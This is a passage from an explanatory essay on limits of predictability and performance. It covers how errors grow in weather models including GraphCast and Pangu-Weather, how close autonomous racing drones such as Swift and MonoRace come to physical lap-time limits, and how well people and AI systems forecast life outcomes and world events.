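Zhang and colleagues repeated the twin experiment with much more detailed models. They used ECMWF's operational model, which had a grid spacing of about 9 km, and started it on three consecutive days in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they ran ten forecasts from slightly different initial conditions. The differences matched the real uncertainty in ECMWF's initial conditions in one set and were a tenth as large in the other. They then compared the forecasts with one another to measure how errors would grow if the model were perfect.

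Forecasts with realistic starting errors took 10 to 12 days to become as different as random weather for the season. With errors a tenth as large, they took 14 to 15 days. The useful range at the 0.6 threshold also rose, from about 10 days to between 13 and 15. The smaller errors grew to the size of today's starting errors in three or four days, after which the two sets of forecasts behaved alike.

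Zhang and colleagues also estimated the benefit of smaller improvements. Dividing each gain by the number of halvings shows how the return shrinks:

| Cut in starting error | Number of halvings | Extra forecast time | Gain per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 1 day | 3.1 days |
| 50% | 1 | 2 days | 2 days |
| 90% | 3.3 | up to 5 days | up to 1.5 days |

With a fixed doubling time, the last column would be constant. The estimates are rough, but the decline is what Lorenz's argument predicts.

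A simple equation fits the measured growth:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The term αε produces ordinary exponential growth, and the factor 1 − ε stops it at the maximum. β represents errors arriving from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms. Because β doesn't depend on ε, an error that starts at zero still grows. Ignoring the last factor, it reaches size ε after ln(1 + αε/β)/α days, which is finite. When the researchers put in a starting error of one ten-billionth of the maximum, the curve was nearly identical to the one for the tenfold improvement. If the equation holds, going beyond that improvement might gain only hours or minutes.

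Smaller weather systems become unpredictable much sooner. The errors saturated within 3 days for features under 200 km wide, within 5 days for those under 400 km and within 10 days for those under 1,000 km. In one winter case, the forecasts first diverged where it was raining, and after three days they differed all around the middle latitudes.

All of this assumes that errors grow in the models as they would in the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a US model that had a 3 km grid, and found that errors grew at a similar rate, though limited resources allowed only one pair of ten-day runs. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method and experiments. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) restated the result as a gain of at most five days, given a nearly perfect model. The team had already acknowledged that future models might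 change the estimate, and thought that models with more small-scale detail would probably shorten it.

Tiny errors in the large-scale pattern may matter more to weather forecasts than small-scale disturbances. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied forecasts of two winter storms in which the initial errors were greatest at the largest scales, and concluded that such errors may often be what limits forecasts of regional weather. A large eddy contains so much energy that a very small percentage error in it can degrade a forecast as much as complete ignorance of a small eddy. If large-scale errors are the limit, measuring the large-scale flow more accurately would improve forecasts more than measuring ever finer detail.

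### A month of weather, with hindsight

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) looked for initial conditions that would keep a forecast close to the real weather for weeks, rather than measuring how quickly two forecasts drift apart. They used a small version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. This version has a one-degree grid, about 110 km at the equator, and uses the weather at two times six hours apart to predict the next six hours.

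Their method uses the fact that a neural network is differentiable, so they could calculate how a small change in any starting value would affect the error days later. For each starting time they did the following:

1. They ran GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 initial conditions.
2. They compared every six-hour step with the weather that ERA5 recorded for that time, and combined the squared errors into one score.
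3. They worked backwards through the network to find how each starting temperature, wind and other value affected the score.
4. They adjusted all the starting values slightly to improve the score, and repeated the process 100 times, or fewer for longer forecasts.
5. They extended the forecast by three days and continued from the adjusted values, until it covered 14 days.

They did this for midnight and noon on every day of 2020, or 732 starting times. Ten days ahead, the squared error fell by an average of 86%, so the typical error fell by about 63%. The squared error fell for every starting time, by between 77% and 91%. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the forecasts to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days, and a statistically detectable advantage over ordinary forecasts lasted 33 days. The strength of the weather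 patterns stayed close to reality for most variables, so the improvement didn't come simply from blurring the forecasts.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Step 2 requires the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim fitted each set of starting conditions to the same days on which they then scored the forecast. In the longest runs, the fitting covered 32 of the 33 days of skill. The runs fitted to 14 days stayed better than ordinary forecasts until nearly day 30, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fitting had kept the forecast close to the real weather until day 14. From then on, it was much like a new forecast started that day.

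The result is not trivial even though the starting values were fitted. In the longest runs, they amounted to only about 1.6% of the values to be reproduced, so GraphCast had to generate the rest using its own rules. Ten times as many rounds of adjustment brought no appreciable further improvement.

The adjusted starts might be closer to the true state of the atmosphere, or they might compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. The researchers tested this by giving all 732 starts to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its improvement peaked at four days, when the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. This suggests that much of the adjustment was specific to GraphCast. The comparison is a little unfair to Pangu-Weather, which can use only one of the two starting times, doesn't take in vertical winds and needed the data converted to a finer grid. But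 the same researchers had found comparable gains in both models in an earlier study of a single heatwave, and that result didn't hold up in the larger sample.

Some of the correction probably fixed real errors in ERA5. On average, it strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. A forecaster could apply this average correction without knowing the future, but it reduced the error by only 1–2% when Vonich and Hakim tried it. Nearly all the benefit came from corrections specific to one date, and the temperature and wind corrections for one date bore little resemblance to those for a date a day or two later.

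Good initial conditions exist even if Lorenz was right, because the real atmosphere started in some state and that state led to the real weather. His limit concerns whether anyone could distinguish that state from others that give the same readings on every instrument. Surprisingly, initial conditions with no detail finer than about 100 km could keep a model on course for a month. Vonich and Hakim think small-scale errors may therefore have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. They also note that Lorenz's 1969 model omitted the temperature contrasts that drive storms in the middle latitudes, a weakness he later acknowledged.

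### The missing butterfly effect

The main reply is that GraphCast's forecasts may stay accurate because the model leaves out the process that limits real forecasts, the rapid growth of small errors. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather for this omission in 2023, and a wider range of AI models in 2026. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, Selz and Craig started groups of forecasts with errors of different sizes and tracked how the errors grew. In a detailed physics-based model, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the AI models, small errors grew no faster than large ones.

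GraphCast behaves similarly. When Vonich and Hakim added small random errors to its starting values, the errors shrank at first and then doubled about once a day. GraphCast is therefore chaotic, but halving the starting error always extends the forecast by about a day. An experiment using such a model would find no absolute limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted, even if the atmosphere had one.

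Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that generate many possible forecasts from the same start. Errors moved from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly. The evidence comes from one starting date, and the clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, which combines physics with a neural network. At a scale of about 400 km, the other three began with about as much spread as ECMWF's forecasts, which left little room for rapid growth.

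Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to coarse training data. They first trained networks of identical design on different amounts of detail from a toy atmosphere devised by Lorenz, which has 8 slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale weather. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. When trained on all the variables at short intervals, a network had a butterfly effect similar to the true one, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

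Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When each was run on its own, the 24-hour network stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days. Small errors also grew much faster in the 1-hour network, starting at small scales and spreading to large ones.

One proposed explanation for why coarse models forecast well is that they learn the average effect of small-scale weather without having to predict the details. For example, a coarse model can learn how thunderstorms usually warm a region without predicting where each storm will occur. A detailed model has to predict those locations, and its mistakes then spread.

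A simpler explanation for part of the decline is that each network adds some error at every step, and the 1-hour network takes many more steps. It needs 48 to reach two days, while the 24-hour network reaches 9.3 days in nine or ten. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, found that a much smaller AI model also forecast further ahead when it jumped directly to the target date than when it took many short steps. But accumulated error doesn't readily explain why the smallest starting errors grew fastest in the 1-hour network, so that pattern is the better evidence for the explanation based on training data.

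Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim to have reproduced the real butterfly effect. ERA5 itself comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km, which is too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms. The 1-hour network also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and its fastest error growth didn't necessarily occur where it was raining.

Another of their experiments shows how much the coarse data simplify the problem. They trained a network to predict past weather from present weather, and its predictions stayed useful up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for a matching network that predicted future weather. Running a physics-based model backwards fails almost at once, because processes such as friction and mixing work in reverse and magnify every error. The network's version of the atmosphere is evidently smoother and more reversible than the real one.

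Researchers still disagree about whether that makes the AI models wrong about large-scale weather. If errors from thunderstorms strongly disturb the large-scale flow, the models underestimate how quickly forecasts must fail. If the effect is weak, leaving it out may be justified, as Vonich and Hakim suggest. They propose running a detailed physics-based model from the adjusted starting conditions, but haven't done so. If the improvement lasted for weeks in that model, it would be much harder to attribute to GraphCast's smoothness.

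### Limits of the atmosphere, of observation and of models

The intrinsic limit is how far ahead anyone could forecast with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect initial conditions. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of about two weeks remains plausible for daily weather in the middle latitudes, but it is not a law of nature like Landauer's principle. Vonich and Hakim cite other twin experiments with detailed models, in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The GraphCast experiment gives reason to doubt that the limit is as firm as textbooks suggest, but it does not establish a longer one.

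The limit set by observation is less doubtful, because ordinary chaos is enough to produce it. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day from the third day on, so by day 30 they would grow by a factor of 2²⁷, or about 130 million. Keeping a temperature error below 1 °C on day 30 would require an error below about a hundred-millionth of a degree on day 3. This growth is also why Vonich and Hakim needed more precise arithmetic for their longest runs. Even if the atmosphere has no butterfly effect, no foreseeable set of instruments could determine the starting conditions that precisely in real time. Smaller improvements are within reach. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, halving today's starting errors would extend the forecast range by about two days.

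The third limit comes from the models. AI has cut the computing needed for a forecast by a factor of at least 10,000, yet forecasts of the daily large-scale pattern still become unreliable after about ten days. This suggests that information now limits these forecasts more than search does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because AI models learn from physics-based reconstructions of past weather and usually start from the same initial conditions as the older models, so they can share those models' errors. Models can probably still improve considerably at forecasting record-breaking storms.

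All these figures also depend on what the forecaster is predicting. According to Kieu, rainfall from individual storm systems is predictable only one or two days ahead. Averages over many forecasts keep some skill for much longer, up to about 23 days in one estimate that Vonich and Hakim cite, because the unpredictable details partly cancel out. Such a forecast can indicate whether a week next month is likely to be wetter than usual, though not whether it will rain on a particular afternoon.

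## Racing drones

In a drone race, small aircraft with four propellers fly through a series of gates, and the first to complete a set number of laps wins. Human pilots steer by remote control, wearing headsets that show video from the drone's camera, while autonomous drones steer themselves. Motor thrust physically limits how fast a drone can fly a track, so every combination of drone and track has a minimum lap time. Researchers can compute that time approximately, and some autonomous drones already come within about 10% of it.

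### How thrust limits lap time

A drone's propellers push it towards the top of its own body. To move forwards it has to tilt, so that part of the thrust drives it forwards and the rest holds it up. Its thrust-to-weight ratio, r, is its maximum thrust divided by its weight. At r = 1 it needs all its thrust to stay in the air. At higher ratios, Pythagoras's theorem gives the greatest horizontal acceleration in level flight:

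a = g√(r² − 1),

where g is 9.81 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity.

Suppose a drone hovers at one gate and has to stop at another, a distance d away. It should accelerate as hard as possible for the first half of the distance and brake as hard as possible for the second. Each half takes √(d/a), so the minimum time is

t = 2√(d/a).

For gates 15 metres apart, this gives:

| Thrust-to-weight ratio | Greatest acceleration | Minimum time | Speed at halfway |
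|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 | 17 m/s² | 1.86 s | 16 m/s |
| 4.1 | 39 m/s² | 1.24 s | 24 m/s |
| 12 | 117 m/s² | 0.72 s | 42 m/s |

*Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza, 2021) computed a time of 1.93 seconds for the drone in the first row. This is longer than the simple formula's result, mainly because a drone can't tilt instantly and has to use the same four propellers to turn and to push itself. The formula also assumes level flight, although the drone would be slightly faster if it sank a little on the way and climbed back.

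Air resistance lowers the limit further. In Foehn and colleagues' model of a racing drone, drag reduces acceleration by 0.4 m/s² for each metre per second of speed. At 20 m/s the reduction is 8 m/s², about a fifth of the acceleration that a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 4 can produce.

Acceleration also limits speed in corners, because following a curve of radius R at speed v requires an acceleration of v²/R. The time for a corner is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the available acceleration, as it is on the straight, so halving a lap time takes about four times the acceleration.

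### Computing the fastest lap

To find the fastest lap on a whole track, Foehn and colleagues divided two and a half laps into 720 steps. A computer then calculated the drone's position, speed, orientation and four propeller thrusts at every step to minimise the total time, while obeying the equations of motion and each propeller's thrust limit. Nobody knew in advance at which step the drone should pass each gate, so they gave every gate a marker that could switch from "not passed" to "passed" only while the drone was within 30 cm of the gate's centre. The calculation took about 40 minutes on a desktop computer.

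They repeated it for several thrust-to-weight ratios and got lap times of 7.14 seconds at a ratio of 2.5, 6.27 at 3.15, 6.10 at 3.3 and 5.81 at 3.6. Starting from the first lap time, the square-root rule predicts the other three to within 0.02 seconds. At a ratio of 4, roughly what their drone could really produce, the rule gives about 5.5 seconds.

They planned the real flight at a thrust-to-weight ratio of 3.3 instead of attempting that lap, because a drone already at full thrust has none left to correct errors. The real drone averaged 6.12 seconds a lap. Two professional pilots, who had practised on the track for hours with equally powerful drones, averaged 6.79 and 6.99 seconds, and their best lap took 6.39 seconds. That lap was only about a sixth longer than the estimated minimum. The recordings suggest that the pilots lost time by often letting the acceleration drop in places where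 the computed lap used all of it.

The computed lap may not be the true optimum, because this kind of calculation can settle on a solution that no small change improves. When Foehn and colleagues computed the fastest way for a drone to drop five metres and hover, one starting guess led to a simple fall that took 1.21 seconds. With a better guess, the drone flipped upside down, used its propellers to accelerate towards the ground and flipped back to brake, which took 0.81 seconds.

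### Following a perfect plan or learning to race

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of controlling a drone on the same track. The first followed a precomputed fastest lap, which specified where the drone should be at each moment. The second followed a precomputed path but chose its own timing. The third was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. In simulation, it earned points for getting closer to the next gate and lost points for crashing or rotating too fast.

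They tested the controllers in a simple simulation, in a more realistic one and on a real drone. An external camera system tracked the real drone's position almost perfectly. Each entry gives the average lap time and the success rate:

| Test | Precomputed lap | Precomputed path | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
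| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The precomputed lap was fastest when the simulation matched the plan, but the real drone crashed immediately after launch. The plan used full thrust, so the drone could not catch up after even a small error.

The network's advantage came from its goal, not from a better method of optimisation. When Song and colleagues trained a network to follow the precomputed lap, it did so less accurately than the conventional controller and also failed in the realistic simulation. A network rewarded for progress through the gates could abandon a plan that no longer suited the drone's position. *Race to Recovery* (2026) likewise calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach for racing and drifting vehicles at the limit of their grip or thrust.

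### Swift against three champions

In 2019, the best autonomous drones took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete a track. By June 2022, a system called Swift could race world champions using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 races, each three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 4.1, and the human pilots had a week to practise.

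| Opponent | Swift's wins | Opponent's wins | Opponent's best race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 5 | 4 | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 4 | 3 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 6 | 3 | 21.160 s |

Swift's best race took 17.465 seconds, about 3% less than Vanover's. The University of Zurich's *Drone race* describes this half-second lead over the whole race as a lead over a single lap, which makes Swift look about three times as far ahead as it was.

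Swift took off 120 milliseconds sooner than the human pilots on average, and it also gained time in tight turns. The humans were faster in some other parts of the track. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the pilots plan only about one gate ahead, while Swift had learned to enter a manoeuvre more slowly if that made the whole manoeuvre faster.

Swift lost ten races: four after hitting a gate, four after colliding with its opponent, and only two because it was slower. Avoiding crashes would have helped it more than flying faster.

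### Abu Dhabi, 2025 and 2026

Kaufmann and colleagues raced Swift on their own track, where they had used an external tracking system to collect training data. In April 2025, an independent competition in Abu Dhabi banned such systems. The organisers supplied the drones, each with one forward-facing camera and basic motion sensors, and set a course of two laps through eleven gates, each 1.5 metres wide.

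*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, built by the MAVLab team at Delft University of Technology. Its controller is a tiny neural network that sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The drone reached 28 m/s and eliminated three human world champions in a row. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) called this the first victory of an autonomous drone over human champions in an international competition.

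MonoRace finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, while no human recorded a time below 19 seconds in the knockout rounds. These times probably exaggerate the difference in top speed, because a pilot whose opponent has crashed has good reason to fly carefully. Neither drone recorded a finishing time in the final. MonoRace couldn't detect other aircraft, and in a separate race with four autonomous drones it flew into one of them and came third.

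A human pilot, the world champion MinChan Kim, won the next championship in January 2026, beating TII Racing's drone in the deciding race of a best-of-nine final. According to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), he waited for the drone to make a mistake and took his chance when it did. TII Racing had the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, with MAVLab 0.8 seconds behind, according to *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (ITWeb, 2026), a release from the organisers.

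DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that an autonomous drone won a major race against three former world champions. This description also fits the 2025 tournament, so the result may not be new.

### Where the remaining time goes

Song and colleagues' results show roughly what makes up the gap between the computed optimum and a real lap. Their network averaged 5.35 seconds on the real drone, 0.43 seconds more than the precomputed lap took in the simple simulation. About half of that gap, 0.22 seconds, appeared even when the network flew in the same simulation. The network lost this time by keeping a safety margin, which let it finish every lap instead of 44% of them. More realistic aerodynamics added 0.12 seconds, and the real drone added another 0.09.

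These differences are small compared with the variation between laps, so the division is only approximate. Extra drag and a weakening battery would slow even a perfect pilot, so some of the last 0.21 seconds isn't a shortfall, and the real drone's fastest possible time is probably above 4.92 seconds. Song and colleagues stress that nobody knows exactly what it is.

The external cameras removed almost all sensing error from this experiment. Without them, a drone has to work out its position from blurred images and motion sensors whose errors accumulate. Kaufmann and colleagues measured the errors of Swift's sensors in flight and added them to a simulation. Controllers trained with perfect information could no longer complete a lap, while Swift, trained with realistic errors, completed every lap and slowed only slightly.

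In Abu Dhabi, too, poor sensing mainly caused crashes. Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed MonoRace's accelerometer past its 16 g limit, after which the drone lost track of its position. It crashed in two of four flights. The team then made the software ignore the sensor at such moments and calculate acceleration from the motor commands, and the drone completed all three remaining flights. Simulations predicted its lap times well but not how often it would crash, because they left out errors in its vision.

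Delay matters because a drone keeps moving while its controller reacts. Swift needs about 40 milliseconds to turn what it senses into a command, compared with 220 milliseconds for an expert human. At 20 m/s, a drone flown by Swift travels 0.8 metres during that delay, and one flown by a human travels 4.4 metres, nearly three times the width of an Abu Dhabi gate. Song and colleagues included a 40-millisecond delay in both simulations, so their figures don't show how much time the delay adds.

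Drones need a safety margin because of sensing errors, delay and model errors, so their effects are hard to separate from the margin's. A controller that had the drone's exact state, reacted instantly and predicted every gust could fly at full thrust and almost touch each gate. Designers of real controllers have to choose how much risk to take. MAVLab's most reliable network took about 23 seconds for two laps and completed 88% of its 43 flights. Its fastest took 16.56 seconds, and the team chose it to race the humans.

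The best safety margin depends on the state of the race. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid crashing, but the autonomous drone Swift had no information about its opponent's position and always flew for the fastest expected time. Swift could therefore win more races with a better strategy, even if its laps got no faster.

### A better motor moves the ceiling

Song and colleagues also built a 520-gram drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12. Their network flew it at full throttle, reached 108 km/h and a peak acceleration above 12 g, and completed all 15 test laps in times close to the computed optimum. On another track, the network set faster laps than three human champions, including Vanover, although it had help from the external cameras.

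According to the formula for two gates, this drone needs 0.72 seconds to cover a distance that takes one like Swift's at least 1.24 seconds. Changing the motors, battery and frame made up a difference that no improvement in Swift's software could. Because the physical limit depends on the drone, drone racing as a task has no fixed best time. Competitions meant to compare software therefore keep the hardware the same. Blasting News' *Anduril lancia l'AI Grand Prix* (2026) reports that all teams will fly identical drones in a contest organised by the defence company Anduril, with a final planned for November 2026.

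More thrust doesn't help a drone that can't keep track of where it is. MonoRace's motors produced at most about 7 g of thrust, and the resulting manoeuvres and vibration already overloaded its accelerometer. A more powerful drone also has less time between gates to correct its course, so without better sensors it may not be able to use all its extra thrust.

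## Forecasting world events, life outcomes and persuasion

Engineers can compute roughly how fast a drone could fly a track, but nobody can compute how well the best possible forecaster would predict an election. Some researchers, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think people are already close to the limit in tasks like this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that machines beat people so badly at chess because people calculate slowly, and that speed matters in few real-world tasks. In many other areas, they expected randomness in the world to cause a high "irreducible error", and thought human performance was already near it.

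Their two examples were forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. They conceded that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

### The lowest score a forecaster can expect

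Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose that the event's true chance, given all the available information, is p, and the forecaster says f. The expected score is

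p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The last term is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. It disappears when f = p, but the other term remains, so nobody can expect to score below p(1 − p). For p = 0.7 this floor is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.22. A forecast of 50%, which takes no knowledge, has an expected score of 0.25, only 0.04 worse than the best possible.

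It therefore takes many questions for a difference in skill to show in the scores. The forecaster who always says 80% scores 0.01 points worse than the perfect one on average, but on any single question scores either 0.05 better or 0.15 worse. It takes about 340 such questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

Nobody can observe p for a single event. An election happens once, and either result is compatible with a chance of 70%. Many forecasts together can show that a forecaster is well calibrated, but not that the forecaster has reached the limit, because better information lowers the limit. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 events a 70% chance and 700 of them happen. The forecasts are well calibrated, but half of the events might really have had a chance of 95% and the other half 45%. Someone with enough information to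 tell the two groups apart would have a floor of about 0.15 instead of 0.21.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide squared errors of any kind in the same way:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the distance between a program's prediction and the true average outcome for those people. For a yes-or-no outcome, the irreducible error is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of a "yes" among people who look identical in the data. A better program or more training examples can reduce the learning error, but only a change in the task, such as collecting different data, can lower the irreducible error.

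### What 160 teams could predict about a family

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, ran a large public test of this kind of prediction, the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. By the time the children were nine, researchers had interviewed the parents, teachers and children repeatedly, tested the children and visited their homes, collecting 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

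The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The organisers measured accuracy as

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

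Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average of the training families for everyone scores 0. The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. After taking square roots, the typical error was only about 11% smaller than that of predicting the average for the first two outcomes, and less than 3% smaller for the other four.

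A simple model with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome or a close proxy measured at age nine. Many of the 160 entries did worse than this model.

The teams used different methods, yet even the predictions that differed most were closer to each other than the best ones were to the actual outcomes. Averaging the predictions did not substantially improve them, whereas averaging co-folding models had helped with antibodies because those models had learned different things. Nearly all the teams also predicted poorly for the same families, typically those with a child whose grades were unusually high or low, or those that had experienced a relatively rare event such as an eviction.

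This pattern suggests that a cleverer method would have gained little from the same data. It doesn't show how much of the error was irreducible, because all the teams learned from the same families and could share the same learning error. They had 2,121 examples for predicting grades. Even if every variable had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, so hardly any child had a close match in the data.

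### Why the predictions missed

Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why the best program had misjudged some children's grades. They chose many children who had done much better or worse than predicted, and the main interviewer didn't know which families these were.

Some causes of the prediction errors came after the last survey used for prediction. One girl, Bella, had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella's schoolwork suffered. One boy, Charles, took online classes from the basement for one term and often played video games instead. His grades averaged 1.75 that term on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a prediction of 3.15. His mother made him work upstairs again, and his grades recovered.

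Other causes were already present but missing from the data. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school, and her grandparents gave her an address that let her enrol in a better school. Her grades averaged 3.75, compared with a predicted 3.04. Sometimes the survey covered a relevant subject, but its answer options were too coarse. At age nine, Hennessey told the interviewers that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's grades averaged 1.25, less than half the predicted 2.71.

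These explanations were made in hindsight, and 40 hand-picked families can't show how much of the total error each kind of cause produced. But the cases do show that the limit on accuracy was specific to this dataset. A survey could have asked about Lola's neighbours or given Hennessey more answers to choose from. The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. A survey taken after Bella's father died would have recorded his death, although predicting her grades from that point would be a different and easier task.

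Salganik and colleagues say their result applies only to six outcomes, one study and one group of people. In a commentary on the Challenge, Garip (2020) asks whether the problem lay as much in the data as in the methods, and suggests that the dataset may have been too small for machine learning to work well. More families would reduce the learning error, but Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life* notes that studies lasting this long rarely recruit more than a few thousand people. The irreducible error would remain even with more families, and some of it may persist however much researchers measure, because the effects of small accidents can grow over a life, as those of small disturbances do in the weather.

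### Are the best forecasters near the floor?

A 2010 study co-authored by Daniel Reeves provides part of the case for a low limit on how accurately anyone can forecast world events. It found that prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, had a typical error only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's for sports results and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. Perhaps the simple models had already captured most of what anyone could predict.

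Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten) that sports leagues work hard to be unpredictable, capping salaries and sharing out new players so that teams are evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and looked separately at American football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. In those games, a leading market's typical error was still 13.0 points, and the simple model's was 13.5.

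Alexander's better evidence is a comparison between sports markets and forecasts about politics and world affairs. A forecaster who says 50% to everything has a Brier score of 0.25. Sports markets improved on that by about 0.04, to 0.21, and professional forecasters on the website Metaculus improved on it by about 0.13, to 0.12. A perfect forecaster would score 0.21 if every match had a 70% favourite, and 0.12 if every question had an answer that was 86% likely. A limit estimated from football is therefore little guide to the limit for geopolitics. Neither score shows the best achievable score in its field, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

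Alexander also tries to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. If a market puts an event at 50% and the event is going to happen, he thinks the best possible forecaster would on average put it between 54% and 62%. He bases this range on analogies, such as how far chess engines have surpassed grandmasters, and on what he admits are rough conversions between scoring scales. He puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%.

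### AI against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Ordinary forecasters were evidently well short of the limit of possible accuracy, but how close the best forecasters come to it remains an open question.

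ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It generates dataset questions automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes market questions, which more often concern one-off events, from prediction platforms.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters' lead over the best models at 0.017 points, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also from the institute,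 reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters and so has a stake in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that every claim of parity compares improving machines with a human baseline that stays fixed. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), it reported scores on that spring's market questions of 0.039 for superforecasters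 and 0.059 for the best AI. The institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in the autumn of 2026.

Market questions also have a problem that new human forecasts won't fix. Entrants can see the current market price, so anyone who copies it will look skilled. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they had received. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. The tie between those two may mean that both are near the lowest achievable error, or only that neither adds much to a price they have both seen.

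Metaculus has run more direct contests between professional forecasters and bots. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that its professionals won by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments. They also won the next one, which began in January 2026 and had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, but the gap had nearly closed. Good Judgment points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that these professionals are not its superforecasters, who work in teams, and says that AI companies haven't accepted its invitation to a direct match.

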